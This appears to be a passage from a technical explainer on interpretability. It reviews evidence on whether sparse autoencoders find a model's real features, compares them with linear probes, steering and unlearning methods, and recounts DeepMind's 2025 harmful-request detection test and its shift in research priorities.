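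On "sun", latent 1 has a strength of (a − b)·a = 1 and latent 2 has a strength of 0, so the reconstruction is a. On "snake", latent 1 has a strength of (a − b)·(a + b) = 1 − 1 = 0 and latent 2 has a strength of 1, so the reconstruction is a + b. Both words come out perfectly, but "snake" now takes one active latent instead of two. If a share p of all tokens are "snake" and a share q are other words that start with S, the average total strength falls from 2p + q to p + q. (This proof lets the second direction be longer than 1. If the SAE fixes every length at 1, as most do, latent 2 needs a strength of √2 on "snake", which is still less than 2.)

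Training therefore favours a latent that fires on words starting with S, except "snake". Someone who labels it from its top examples will write "starts with S" and miss the exception.

Chanin and colleagues confirmed this by training small SAEs on four artificial features. The SAE recovered all four when they occurred independently, but learned the absorbed version when one feature occurred only together with another. A weaker form of absorption appeared even when the first feature occurred without the second 5 per cent of the time.

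They also traced a case in one of the Gemma Scope SAEs, where one latent detects words that start with S with an F1 of 0.81. It is inactive on "short", where a latent for variants of that word is active instead. They compared both latents with a linear probe for the letter S, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. The "short" latent's similarity to the probe was only 0.12, about a fifth of the S latent's. But it was about five times as active, so it added about as much of the "starts with S" direction. Setting it to zero affected the model's spelling far more than doing the same to any other latent. The effect disappeared when they removed the part of the latent along the probe's direction before setting the latent to zero. This is strong evidence that the "short" latent carried the spelling information.

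Absorption occurred in every SAE tested, including hundreds of published ones, and was more common in SAEs with larger dictionaries or fewer active latents. The count is probably too low, because it includes only cases where the main latent is completely inactive and a single other latent activates in its place.

Absorption can make a latent's label misleading, even though the SAE loses no information because its reconstruction stays the same. A latent that appears to detect deception could stay inactive on some kinds of deception, and its top examples would not show this.

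### Different seeds and sizes

If SAEs find a model's own concepts, two SAEs trained on the same activations should find the same ones. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of SAEs that differed only in the random seed for their initial weights. The order of latents is arbitrary, so they paired the latents of the two SAEs with an algorithm that maximizes average similarity. They counted a latent as shared if matching by encoder weights and matching by decoder directions gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both cases.

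Two SAEs with about 33,000 latents each, trained on the small model Pythia-160M from different random seeds, shared only 42 per cent of their latents. For SAEs with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, the figure was 30 per cent. The share of unmatched latents fell only slowly as more seeds were added. With nine SAEs on Pythia-160M, about 35 per cent of one SAE's latents still had no match in any of the other eight.

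Many of these unmatched latents are easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.87 out of 1 in an automated test. Its closest match in the other SAE responded to characters inside longer words. On average, latents shared by more SAEs had better descriptions, and the most frequently active latents tended to appear in all nine SAEs. The latent for Arabic script that Bricken and colleagues found in two separately trained models may therefore have been an unusually favourable example.

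Overlap was higher in smaller dictionaries and after longer training. It was also higher in ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty than in TopK SAEs, which may be why earlier studies of small ReLU SAEs reported that over 90 per cent of latents were shared. Paulo and Belrose attribute the differences to the training objective, which has many low points where training can settle. They advise treating an SAE's latents as one useful way to divide up the activations. Their result rules out the idea that one training run produces a complete list of features, but it doesn't show that the unmatched latents are false.

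What an SAE finds also depends on its dictionary size. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether a larger SAE finds new concepts or only subdivides those of a smaller one. They added latents from the larger SAE to the smaller one and measured the change in reconstruction. A latent that improved the reconstruction supplied information the smaller SAE had missed, while one that worsened it repeated information the smaller SAE already represented, which was then counted twice.

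In GPT-2 Small, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) with 1,536 latents had 657 with no close match in an SAE with 768 latents, including one for the phrase "make sure". Small SAEs are therefore incomplete. But some latents in the larger SAEs resembled several latents in a smaller one, which suggested that they were combinations of those smaller-SAE latents.

Rewarding sparsity leads to these combinations much as it leads to absorption. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE can use six latents, one for each colour and each shape, and a blue square activates two. A larger SAE can use nine, one for each combination of colour and shape, so a blue square activates only one. The larger SAE scores better on sparsity but has no separate latent for "blue".

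Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations by training an SAE, which they called a meta-SAE, on the 49,152 directions in another SAE's dictionary. The meta-SAE had 2,304 latents and used about four of them to describe each direction. It split the direction for "Einstein" into parts for science, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words that start with a capital E. As a check, they gave GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, descriptions of a latent's parts and asked it to pick the original latent out of five. It was right 73 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing.

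The meta-SAE explained only 55 per cent of the variation in the directions. A readable split also doesn't prove that the model builds "Einstein" from those parts, since related concepts may have similar directions. The case against a single correct dictionary size is stronger, because the missing latents also support it. Leask and colleagues recommend trying several sizes and choosing the one that suits the task.

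### SAEs trained on random transformers

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on random versions of the same models. In some versions, they replaced every weight with random values that had the same average and spread as the originals. In others, they kept the learned token embeddings and randomized the other weights the same way, or used the models as they were before any training. As a control, they fed a trained model fresh noise in place of each token's embedding, so the same token had a different embedding each time it appeared.

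A language model described 100 latents from each SAE, then used the descriptions to judge which marked tokens had activated each latent. For the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. For the smallest models, the random versions scored lower than the trained ones. This may explain why Bricken and colleagues, who shuffled the weights of a one-layer model, found the resulting latents much harder to interpret.

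Random layers can give readable latents because the text already has structure. If an activation is a sum of a few directions, multiplying it by a random matrix gives a sum of the same number of new directions with the same strengths. A word that had its own direction before the random layer still has one afterwards. An SAE can find that direction, and describing its latent as "the word serendipitous" will be accurate even though the model has learned nothing.

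The researchers therefore also measured how widely each latent's activity was spread over different tokens. In random models, latents stayed tied to one or a few tokens at every layer. In trained models, the spread increased in later layers, as expected if those layers represent more abstract concepts. The standard scores miss this difference. Spread alone is a poor replacement for them, however, because the noise control also had a high spread. Heap and colleagues argue that a high average score is not evidence that SAEs find anything extra in trained models, but they do not claim that SAEs find nothing extra.

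### Recovering features from artificial data

A more direct test is to build activations from known features and see whether an SAE finds them. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space. They made each artificial activation by adding about 20 of these directions at varying strengths. They gave the SAEs the right dictionary size and the right number of active latents, which nobody knows for a real model.

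They tested TopK, JumpReLU, Matryoshka and BatchTopK SAEs. BatchTopK keeps the largest values across a whole batch of tokens, so some tokens can have more active latents than others. They measured the cosine similarity between each true direction and its nearest latent, with 0.8 as the threshold for a good match.

In the simpler version, every feature was equally common. TopK recovered 99.9 per cent of the features. The other three designs explained about 67 per cent of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. BatchTopK, for example, found 3 out of 3,200. In the more realistic version, some features were thousands of times as common as others. All four designs explained about 71 per cent of the variance, but TopK recovered 43 per cent of the features and the others only 7 to 9 per cent. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common.

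The feature frequencies partly explain how an SAE can account for 71 per cent of the variance while missing nine features in ten. In the distribution Korznikov and colleagues used, the most common 8 per cent of features make up roughly 55 per cent of all activity. An SAE that finds these and covers the rest with arbitrary directions will reconstruct most of the variance. An SAE could not do this in the simpler version, but wrong directions still explained two-thirds of the variance, because 3,200 directions in 100 dimensions offer many ways to approximate the same point.

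TopK's success shows that the simpler task was solvable, so the other designs' failures can't be blamed on the task. Korznikov and colleagues attribute TopK's advantage to its strict limit on active latents, which leaves less room for alternative solutions. But their later experiments found no such advantage on real activations, and Paulo and Belrose had found TopK latents less consistent across seeds than those of ReLU SAEs. If TopK recovered the true features of real models, SAEs trained from different seeds should agree more often.

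The artificial data also differ from a real model's activations. The features occur independently, and Korznikov and colleagues argue that realistic correlations would only make the task harder. But a real model has many more dimensions, which should make the task easier because random directions overlap less. The overlap between two random directions is typically about 0.1 in 100 dimensions and 0.02 in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B. The experiment therefore shows that an SAE can have high explained variance and still fail almost completely, but we can't infer from it how badly SAEs fail on language models.

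### Freezing parts of the SAE at random values

Korznikov and colleagues then trained SAEs on real activations, where the true features are unknown. They used two layers of Gemma 2 2B and one of Llama 3 8B, and compared ordinary SAEs with three restricted versions. A frozen decoder keeps its random initial directions, so only the encoder learns. A frozen encoder keeps its random weights, so only the decoder and the activation thresholds learn. A soft-frozen decoder can learn, but each direction must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. They got the idea for this last version from ordinary training, where one SAE already explained 80 per cent of the variance after 5 per cent of the steps, compared with 86 per cent at the end. At that early point, most of its directions had barely moved.

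They compared the versions on explained variance and three other measures.

The interpretability test had GPT-4o mini describe 200 latents and then predict which of 100 texts would activate each one. Half the texts activated the latent, so guessing would score 0.5.

For probing, they chose the latent that best separated two groups of texts, such as positive and negative reviews, and trained a classifier on that latent alone. Guessing would again score 0.5.

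The editing test replaces some of the latent values for a word such as "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". A good edit makes the model place Paris in Japan but still say that its people speak French. The score is the average of two parts, one for changing the intended fact and one for leaving the other facts unchanged.

Among the handicapped versions, the soft-frozen decoder scored best on interpretability (0.87, against 0.90 for the fully trained SAE) and editing (0.73 against 0.72). The frozen decoder scored best on probing (0.69 against 0.72). All scores are averages over three seeds for BatchTopK SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B.

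| Version | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

None of the handicapped versions matches the trained SAE on every measure. The researchers drew the directions of the frozen decoder in the table from a distribution with the same overall shape as the real activations, which gave it an advantage. With uniformly random directions, the frozen decoder explained 43 per cent of the variance and scored 0.669 on probing.

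The statistics also favour training more than the headline scores suggest. Across 30 comparisons, the fully trained SAE was significantly better on explained variance in all 30, on probing in 21 and on editing in 20. With only three seeds, the remaining comparisons cannot show that the versions perform equally well.

An edit that changed nothing would get about 0.5 on the editing score, because it would fail completely on the first part and succeed completely on the second. The frozen decoder's 0.554 is close to that. On the other Gemma layer and on Llama, every version, including the fully trained SAEs, scored between about 0.48 and 0.53. The versions are nearly tied there because none of them edits the model well.

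Even with these reservations, the experiment shows that good scores on the standard measures do not prove that an SAE has found a model's features. If an SAE with directions close to random can score 0.87 on interpretability, a score of 0.90 is little evidence that a fully trained SAE has the right directions. Adebayo and colleagues used similar reasoning in their 2018 randomization test, but they randomized the network being explained, whereas Korznikov and colleagues left the network intact and randomized part of the SAE.

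This difference limits what we can conclude about the latents from these results, because every handicapped version still learns from a trained model. With a frozen decoder, the encoder learns when each latent should be active, and the interpretability and probing scores depend only on that activity. A latent with a random decoder direction can therefore reliably detect measurements or kind words, which justifies its good score. The direction matters for steering or editing the model, where the frozen decoder did poorly.

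The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than its name suggests. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can be written as

d = 0.8 × random start + 0.6 × learned part

where both parts have length 1 and are at right angles. If the learned part points along a true feature, the cosine similarity with that feature is about 0.6, about 30 times the typical overlap between random directions in this space. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a given feature has practically no chance of falling within the region that any of the directions can reach. That rules out a close match but not a partial one, and a partial match may be enough for an edit. When they raised the limit from 0.8 to 0.95, which reduces the learned part to about 0.31, the editing score fell from 0.728 to 0.681.

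The frozen encoder is the hardest test of interpretability because training cannot change which pattern each latent responds to. Only about 30 per cent of its latents scored above 0.7, so this version was clearly worse than a trained SAE. The high scores of those latents fit the finding by Bolukbasi and colleagues that people see patterns in the top examples for random directions. Among tens of thousands of latents, some will also match a concept by chance, which inflates a probing score based on the single best latent.

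Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not as a reason to abandon them. They ask anyone who proposes a new design to train all three handicapped versions alongside it on the same data, use several seeds, and report the gap on each measure separately. A design that beat the handicapped versions by a wide margin would have stronger evidence behind it than any SAE in their study.

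### Turning the comparison into a statistical test

Deciding whether a gap is wide enough takes a statistical test. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes one that applies to any method with a score. The researcher computes the score on the trained model and on B randomized models, and then calculates

p = (1 + number of randomized models that score at least as high) / (B + 1)

This p-value is small only if the trained model beats nearly all the randomized ones. With 20 randomized models, the lowest possible value is 1/21, just under the usual threshold of 0.05. Replacing the randomized models with partly trained ones tests what the later stages of training added.

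The test takes little compute for a linear probe but much more for an SAE, because each randomized model needs its own SAE. Korznikov and colleagues' SAEs took about 12 hours each to train on one graphics processor, so training 20 would take ten days for a single layer. Even so, the overlapping scores that Heap and colleagues found suggest that interpretability scores for large models would often fail the test.

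The paper itself calls this kind of test a low bar. Dictionaries trained from different seeds reconstruct the same activations about equally well, and a test against random models would accept all of them. The paper recommends reporting all the explanations that fit, rather than an arbitrary one. For SAEs, a practical step toward this would be to train several and mark which latents recur. The paper also suggests restricting what counts as an acceptable explanation, so that fewer fit.

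### Nested dictionaries as a repair

Matryoshka SAEs impose a restriction of this kind, since each nested dictionary has to reconstruct the input without the larger ones. In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) tried both fixing the dictionary sizes in advance and drawing them at random for each training batch.

The "snake" example shows why this should reduce absorption. Suppose the latent for "starts with S" belongs to the smallest dictionary and the latent for "snake" only to a larger one. The activation is a + b. If the first latent is inactive on "snake", the smallest dictionary reconstructs nothing, and its squared error is 2. If it is active, the reconstruction is a and the error falls to 1. Absorption therefore increases the smallest dictionary's error, which can outweigh the saving in sparsity. This doesn't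 discourage absorption between two latents that always enter the dictionary together, because no smaller dictionary contains only one of them.

According to *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), Matryoshka SAEs tend to be the best or close to the best on benchmarks for probing with a few latents, removing a chosen concept and removing spurious correlations. Their results also hold steady or improve as the dictionary grows, whereas absorption gets worse with size in ordinary SAEs. But training Matryoshka SAEs still does not reliably produce the same latents across runs with different seeds or sparsity levels.

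Matryoshka SAEs also did poorly when the true features were known. In the realistic version of the artificial data, they found slightly more features of medium frequency than BatchTopK and JumpReLU did, but missed some of the most common ones. That test was somewhat unfair to them, because independent features have no hierarchy for nested dictionaries to capture. Korznikov and colleagues also ran the four designs on SynthSAEBench, which uses artificial data with more structured correlations. With 20 active latents, the average cosine similarity between true features and their nearest latents was 0.31 for Matryoshka and 0.64 for TopK. With 100, it was 0.38 and 0.83. Matryoshka came last of the four designs both times.

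## Linear probes, practical tests and DeepMind's 2025 decision

An SAE can miss many of a model's features and still be useful, so in 2024 and 2025 several teams compared SAEs with simpler tools on practical tasks. One of the strongest of these tools was the linear probe, a much older method that researchers had also disputed in 2019 and 2020.

### Control tasks for probes

A linear probe multiplies each number in an activation h by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and converts the total to a probability:

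p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

Researchers fit w and b to labelled examples without changing the model. In 2016, Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio used linear probes to study the intermediate layers of neural networks. Others soon probed language models for parts of speech, grammar and meaning. They often used small neural networks instead of linear probes, in case the model encoded a property nonlinearly. The probes were usually accurate, which seemed to show that the models had learned the structure of language.

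A probe also learns during its own training, however, so it may have worked out the task for itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe can learn by memorizing words. For part-of-speech tagging, they gave every distinct word a random tag out of 45 and kept that tag wherever the word appeared, so that "ran" might always count as an adjective. No language model has learned these tags. A probe can get them right only by recognizing each word and memorizing its tag. Hewitt and Liang then compared the two accuracies:

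selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

They probed ELMo, a language model built from LSTMs. A linear probe scored 97.2 per cent on the real tags and 71.2 on the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3 and 92.8, a selectivity of only 4.5. Although the two were almost equally accurate on the real tags, the second could have memorized most of its answers. Shrinking its hidden layer from 1,000 numbers to 10 raised its selectivity to 16.6 and barely reduced its accuracy.

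Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second, but less selective (26.0 versus 31.4). The first layer's higher accuracy may only reflect that words are easier to identify from it, which helps a probe that memorizes.

One weakness of the control task is that a probe's score on random tags depends partly on the model, because the probe can recognize a word only if the activations reveal it. This problem affected a new kind of probe in *Probing via Prompting* (2022), which scored 74.5 per cent on random tags. That score made it the least selective probe in the study, although the other experiments suggested the opposite. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) had already proposed a different score, based on how compactly the labels can be encoded using the activations. This score reflects how hard the labels are to learn as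 well as the probe's final accuracy, and researchers don't have to tune the probe for selectivity.

Researchers still use control tasks, adapted to newer questions. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether patching in a state from a model's written reasoning would succeed. Earlier states succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by recognizing a state's position. The researchers therefore shuffled the labels among states at the same position and trained control probes on the shuffled labels. All 50 main probes beat their controls.

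### Information that the model does not use

Even a selective probe may detect information that the model ignores, such as the number d in the two-number example of a dormant pathway.

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested whether BERT uses a property by removing information about it. They trained a linear probe on BERT's last layer to detect the property, deleted the directions the probe relied on, and trained a new probe on what was left. They repeated this until no linear probe could do noticeably better than always choosing the most common label. Then they had BERT predict words from the altered activations and compared the results with those from deleting the same number of random directions.

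BERT's original accuracy at predicting words was about 94 per cent. The table gives all results in per cent.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Always choosing the most common label | Word prediction without the property | Word prediction without random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 11.4 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, 45 types | 89.5 | 13.2 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, 12 types | 92.3 | 31.8 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
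| Names of people, places etc. | 93.5 | 86.1 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 59.3 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 58.5 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Information about parts of speech matters to BERT's predictions, since deleting it did far more harm than deleting random directions. The probes also detected the start and end of phrases well, yet deleting that information made the predictions very slightly better. Across the six properties, probe accuracy did not correlate significantly with importance to the predictions. The result for grammatical relations is hard to interpret, because the procedure deleted 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions, and random deletion was almost as destructive.

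The finding about phrases depends on whether BERT's input includes the word it has to predict, as it did in these tests. When Elazar and colleagues hid that word, as in BERT's original training, deleting information about phrase boundaries reduced accuracy by 0.8 and 1.5 points, compared with 0.3 and 0.4 for deleting random directions. BERT may also use this information in earlier layers but not in the last one.

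Repeating the deletion matters because a network can encode a property along several directions, and deleting one leaves the others. *Refit the Probe* (2026) has this warning as its subtitle, "Single-Direction Ablation Is Not a Necessity Test".

These doubts apply to probes used as explanations, and much less to probes used as detectors. A company that wants to flag harmful requests needs a direction that separates them from harmless ones, whether or not the model's answer depends on that direction. A detector fails when it has learned a coincidental pattern in its training data that is missing from later requests. SAEs seemed to offer a remedy, because if each latent represents one concept, a probe that uses only a few latents should have fewer coincidental patterns to learn.

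### SAE probes on 113 datasets

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as whether a headline made the front page or whether an athlete plays basketball. They ran each text through Gemma 2 9B and took the layer 20 activation at the last token. To build an SAE probe, they picked the 16 or 128 latents whose average activity differed most between the two classes and trained a linear classifier on them. They compared these probes with five common methods trained on the raw activations, including logistic regression, the standard linear probe.

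They measured performance with the AUROC, the probability that a classifier gives a random positive example a higher score than a random negative one. Random guessing scores 0.5. For each dataset, they chose the method that did best on validation data and measured it on separate test data. They did this once with SAE probes among the candidates and once without. The comparison shows how much adding SAE probes would help someone who must choose a method before seeing the test results. With plentiful data, the procedure selected an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average test AUROC was slightly lower than without SAE probes.

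Kantamneni and colleagues expected SAEs to do better under difficult conditions. They cut the training data to as few as two examples, made one class rare, and flipped up to half of the labels. On average, SAE probes did not improve results in any of these conditions. On eight datasets with altered test examples, such as text translated into another language or historical figures replaced with cartoon characters, SAE probes often generalized worse than logistic regression.

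A latent for the phrase "living room" identified English sentences containing the phrase with an AUROC of 0.99, but scored only 0.64 when the researchers translated the test sentences into French. It did not respond to the French phrase at all. The latent was easy to interpret and its label was correct for English, but it covered a narrower concept than the label suggested.

An earlier study at Anthropic had found a slight advantage for SAE probes in detecting dangerous biology questions. It took each latent's highest activation anywhere in the prompt, not just at the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues did the same, the share of datasets on which SAE probes won rose from 2.2 to 19.6 per cent. Then they gave the rival method the whole prompt too, with a probe that learns which tokens to attend to:

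score = Σₜ αₜ (hₜ · v)

Here hₜ is the activation at token t, v is the probe's direction, and the attention weights αₜ come from a learned query. The SAE probes' share of wins fell to 8.7 per cent, so more than half of their apparent gain had come from a weak baseline.

SAEs helped the researchers find faults in the data. In a set of texts by people and by ChatGPT, a punctuation latent separated the two well because ChatGPT's texts more often ended in a full stop. Another latent exposed wrong labels in a well-known collection of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. But the researchers made the same discoveries with logistic regression by looking at the sentences or tokens it scored highest. SAEs were still somewhat more convenient, since many latents already have descriptions and several latents can point to separate faults at once.

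Kantamneni and colleagues present their study as one data point on SAEs, not a conclusive test. They note that even a perfect list of a model's concepts might improve probes only slightly, in which case the comparison would be weak evidence about whether the latents are right.

### Steering and the quality of labels

In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared methods on detection and steering. They took 500 concepts from the published labels of Gemma Scope latents and had GPT-4o mini write 144 training examples for each. They ran the tests on two layers each of Gemma 2 2B and 9B.

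For steering, each method had to make the model work a concept into its answers to ordinary instructions. A language model gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 points for the presence of the concept (c), for following the instruction (i) and for fluency (f). The total was their harmonic mean:

score = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

An answer scores 0 if it is fluent and relevant but leaves out the concept, or if it repeats the concept but ignores the instruction. The table shows averages over the four layers.

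| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| SAE latent chosen by its published label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent chosen with the training examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | not tested |

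For steering, asking the model to mention the concept worked far better than any activation intervention shown here. The linear probe was among the best detectors, but it steered even worse than the SAE. Steering with the difference between the average activations with and without the concept worked better than using the probe or the SAE.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, point to a statistical result from brain imaging that helps to explain this: the weights that best detect a signal need not match the pattern the signal produces. Suppose a concept adds s to the first of two numbers, while unrelated noise adds n to both:

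activation = (s + n, n)

If an activation is (s + n, n), where s is the concept's signal and n is noise, a probe with weights (1, −1) recovers s exactly because the noise cancels. But steering along (1, −1) also lowers the second number, which the concept doesn't affect. If the noise is the same on average in both classes, the difference between their average activations lies along (1, 0), the concept's direction. A probe direction that detects a concept well can therefore be a poor direction for steering, even when the model uses the concept.

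The detection results also show that much of the SAEs' failure came from their labels. Using the training examples rather than the labels to choose the latent raised the AUROC from 0.695 to 0.917, but this was hardly better than counting words. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the published labels, which a language model wrote, tend to describe individual words and miss more abstract meanings.

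Better selection of latents also helps with steering. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) distinguish latents that respond to something in the input from latents that change the output. In their example, strengthening a latent that detects the word "primary" had no useful effect, and eventually the model began repeating "school". Strengthening a latent that promotes words for hair made the model write a coherent sentence about a girl's hair. To find latents that change the output, they strengthen each latent on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and check whether the words it should promote become more likely. This takes one run of the model per latent.

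At layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, the SAE latents that passed Arad and colleagues' strictest filter scored 0.546, compared with 0.191 for SAEs in AxBench, where LoRA scored 0.602 and prompting 1.075. The comparison favors SAEs because the filter drops concepts without a good latent, while the other methods were tested on all 500. Even without the filter, Arad and colleagues got 0.293, so part of the improvement came from something other than filtering.

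Jørgensen and Hansen replaced the published labels with topic tags that people had added to posts on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. They matched latents to tags by how well a latent's activity predicted the tag. On several sites, steering with the matched latents came close to AxBench's LoRA score. It still fell short of prompting, and the results again covered only the best matches. Jørgensen and Hansen call steering with latents "controlled damage" and see more use for it in research than in products. Researchers are still studying how to choose latents for steering. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that the latents with the highest statistical scores are often not the best choices.

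### Removing dangerous knowledge

SAEs seemed well suited to deleting knowledge from a model, since one could find the relevant latents and switch them off. Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024) tested this in *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, starting with 1,273 multiple-choice questions on biology that could help someone make a weapon. To exclude lucky guesses, they kept only the questions that the model answered correctly in all 24 orders of the four options, which left 172 for Gemma 2B.

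Setting latents to zero did not work. On a question about antibiotic resistance in bats, for example, a latent for evolution and adaptation was active on the correct option, but with that latent at zero the model still gave the correct answer a probability above 0.99. The model changed its answer only when the researchers set the latent to about −20 wherever it was active, and then it chose a particular wrong option with equal confidence. The change held for 19 of the 24 possible orders of the answer options. It is unclear whether this counts as forgetting, because a model that had lost the knowledge might be expected to guess.

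They then intervened on 10 to 50 latents at once in Gemma 2 2B and compared the results with Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), which fine-tunes a few layers to disrupt the model's activations on dangerous text and preserve them on other text. Both methods could remove a similar amount of knowledge. The SAE method damaged the model's answers on subjects such as history and geography more than RMU did, though it seemed to damage predictions of ordinary text less.

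Farrell and colleagues also tested whether the latents' directions mattered, or whether any large disturbance would have the same effect. They still used the biology latents to determine when to intervene, but pushed the activation along the directions of random latents. This worked much less well in Gemma 2 2B, which suggests that the directions mattered. In the older Gemma 2B it worked just as well as before, so the SAE may have served only as a detector that triggered the damage in that model.

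RMU is also an imperfect standard. Other researchers recovered much of the supposedly lost knowledge by removing a single direction from the activations. Farrell and colleagues concluded that SAEs, or the techniques for intervening with them, would have to improve to compete with fine-tuning. Researchers have kept trying to use SAEs for unlearning, in papers such as *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) and *Test-Time Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder* (2026).

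### DeepMind's test with harmful requests

The most influential comparison came from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which had invested heavily in SAEs. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues described testing whether SAEs could do anything useful that simpler methods could not. They chose the task of detecting harmful intent in requests to a chatbot, even when the user had disguised it with a jailbreak, a text designed to get around the model's refusal.

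The researchers expected SAEs to have an advantage on unfamiliar data, so they tested them on data that differed from the training data in several ways. The training set combined harmful requests from one public collection with harmless ones from another, and the out-of-distribution (OOD) set came from other sources. Four jailbreaks appeared only in training and two only in the OOD set. The researchers also wrote harmless requests that looked harmful, such as asking the model to count the words in a dangerous instruction. In the OOD set, these requests used different tasks, such as giving synonyms. There were 4,046 training, 1,014 validation and 3,850 OOD examples.

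All the probes used layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. A linear probe on the raw activations reached an AUROC of 1.0 on the training and validation data and 0.999 on the out-of-distribution data.

The best single latent did much worse than the linear probe and could not fit the training set. Probes on five or more latents came close to the linear probe on in-distribution data, and about 20 latents were enough to fit the training set. But these probes lost more accuracy on the out-of-distribution data than the linear probe did, the opposite of what the team had predicted.

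The Gemma Scope SAEs may have done poorly because they had not been trained on a chat model's own replies. The team trained new SAEs on conversations and fine-tuned the old ones. Both helped about equally, but fine-tuning closed only about half of the gap.

The DeepMind researchers also trained linear probes on the SAE's reconstruction of the activation, to test whether the SAE had discarded information the probe needed. On familiar data, the AUROC fell by 0.002 or less. On out-of-distribution (OOD) data, it fell by 0.048 with the original SAEs and by 0.039 with fine-tuned ones. The OOD probe ranked a harmless request above a harmful one in about one pair in a thousand with the raw activations, and in about fifty with the original SAEs' reconstructions. The lost information hardly mattered until the data changed, and Friedman and colleagues saw a similar pattern in their simplified bracket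 models.

The SAEs had one success, which complicates their comparison with linear probes. In an early version of the experiment, one of the best latents for separating the two classes responded to question marks, because the harmless data included questions while the harmful data contained only instructions. The team removed this and other differences in format before training the final probes. Without the SAE, the linear probe might have learned to rely on question marks and failed on new data. Smith and colleagues think they might have found the flaw by other means, since Kantamneni and colleagues had found similar ones with ordinary probes.

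### What the team concluded

Smith and colleagues give several possible reasons for the failure and suspect that more than one applies. "Harmful intent" may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE would need many latents to express it. That would be a flaw in the method itself, because people want to detect concepts of this kind. Or the concept may be simple, but the SAE may have learned its components badly or missed some of them, as the tests for absorption and incomplete dictionaries suggest. Better training could correct that. Finally, an SAE represents accidental patterns as readily as meaningful ones, so a probe on its latents may be no more likely to rely on the meaningful ones.

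The experiment can't separate these explanations. It also covered only one task, on which the linear probe was nearly perfect, so no method could have shown a clear advantage over it. The team said the result alone would not have changed their plans. They gave more weight to its agreement with the studies of probing, steering and unlearning, and with work by Apollo Research in which linear probes also detected deception better than SAE probes. They argued that if SAEs were a great advance, it should have been easier to find tasks on which SAEs did better than other methods.

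The DeepMind researchers decided to give research on improving sparse autoencoders (SAEs) a lower priority for the time being, and speculated that the field had invested too much in it. They still expected SAEs to help with exploring unexplained behaviour, and did not conclude that others should stop working on them. They praised Matryoshka SAEs as a sign that some flaws could be corrected. They asked researchers to study what limits SAEs on practical tasks instead of concentrating on small gains in sparsity and reconstruction.

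Some later accounts overstated the scope of DeepMind's decision. The newsletter edition of Hendrycks and Hiscott's essay *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) states that DeepMind was giving less priority to all of mechanistic interpretability, the study of models' internals. The edition on the AI Frontiers website correctly limits the statement to SAEs.

### The pragmatic turn and Claude Sonnet 4.5

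In December 2025, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced a broader change. The team no longer aimed mainly to explain completely how networks work. It would choose problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI and measure progress on "proxy tasks", tasks on today's models that stand in for the real goal. It would try the simplest methods first, including prompting, probes and reading the model's written reasoning.

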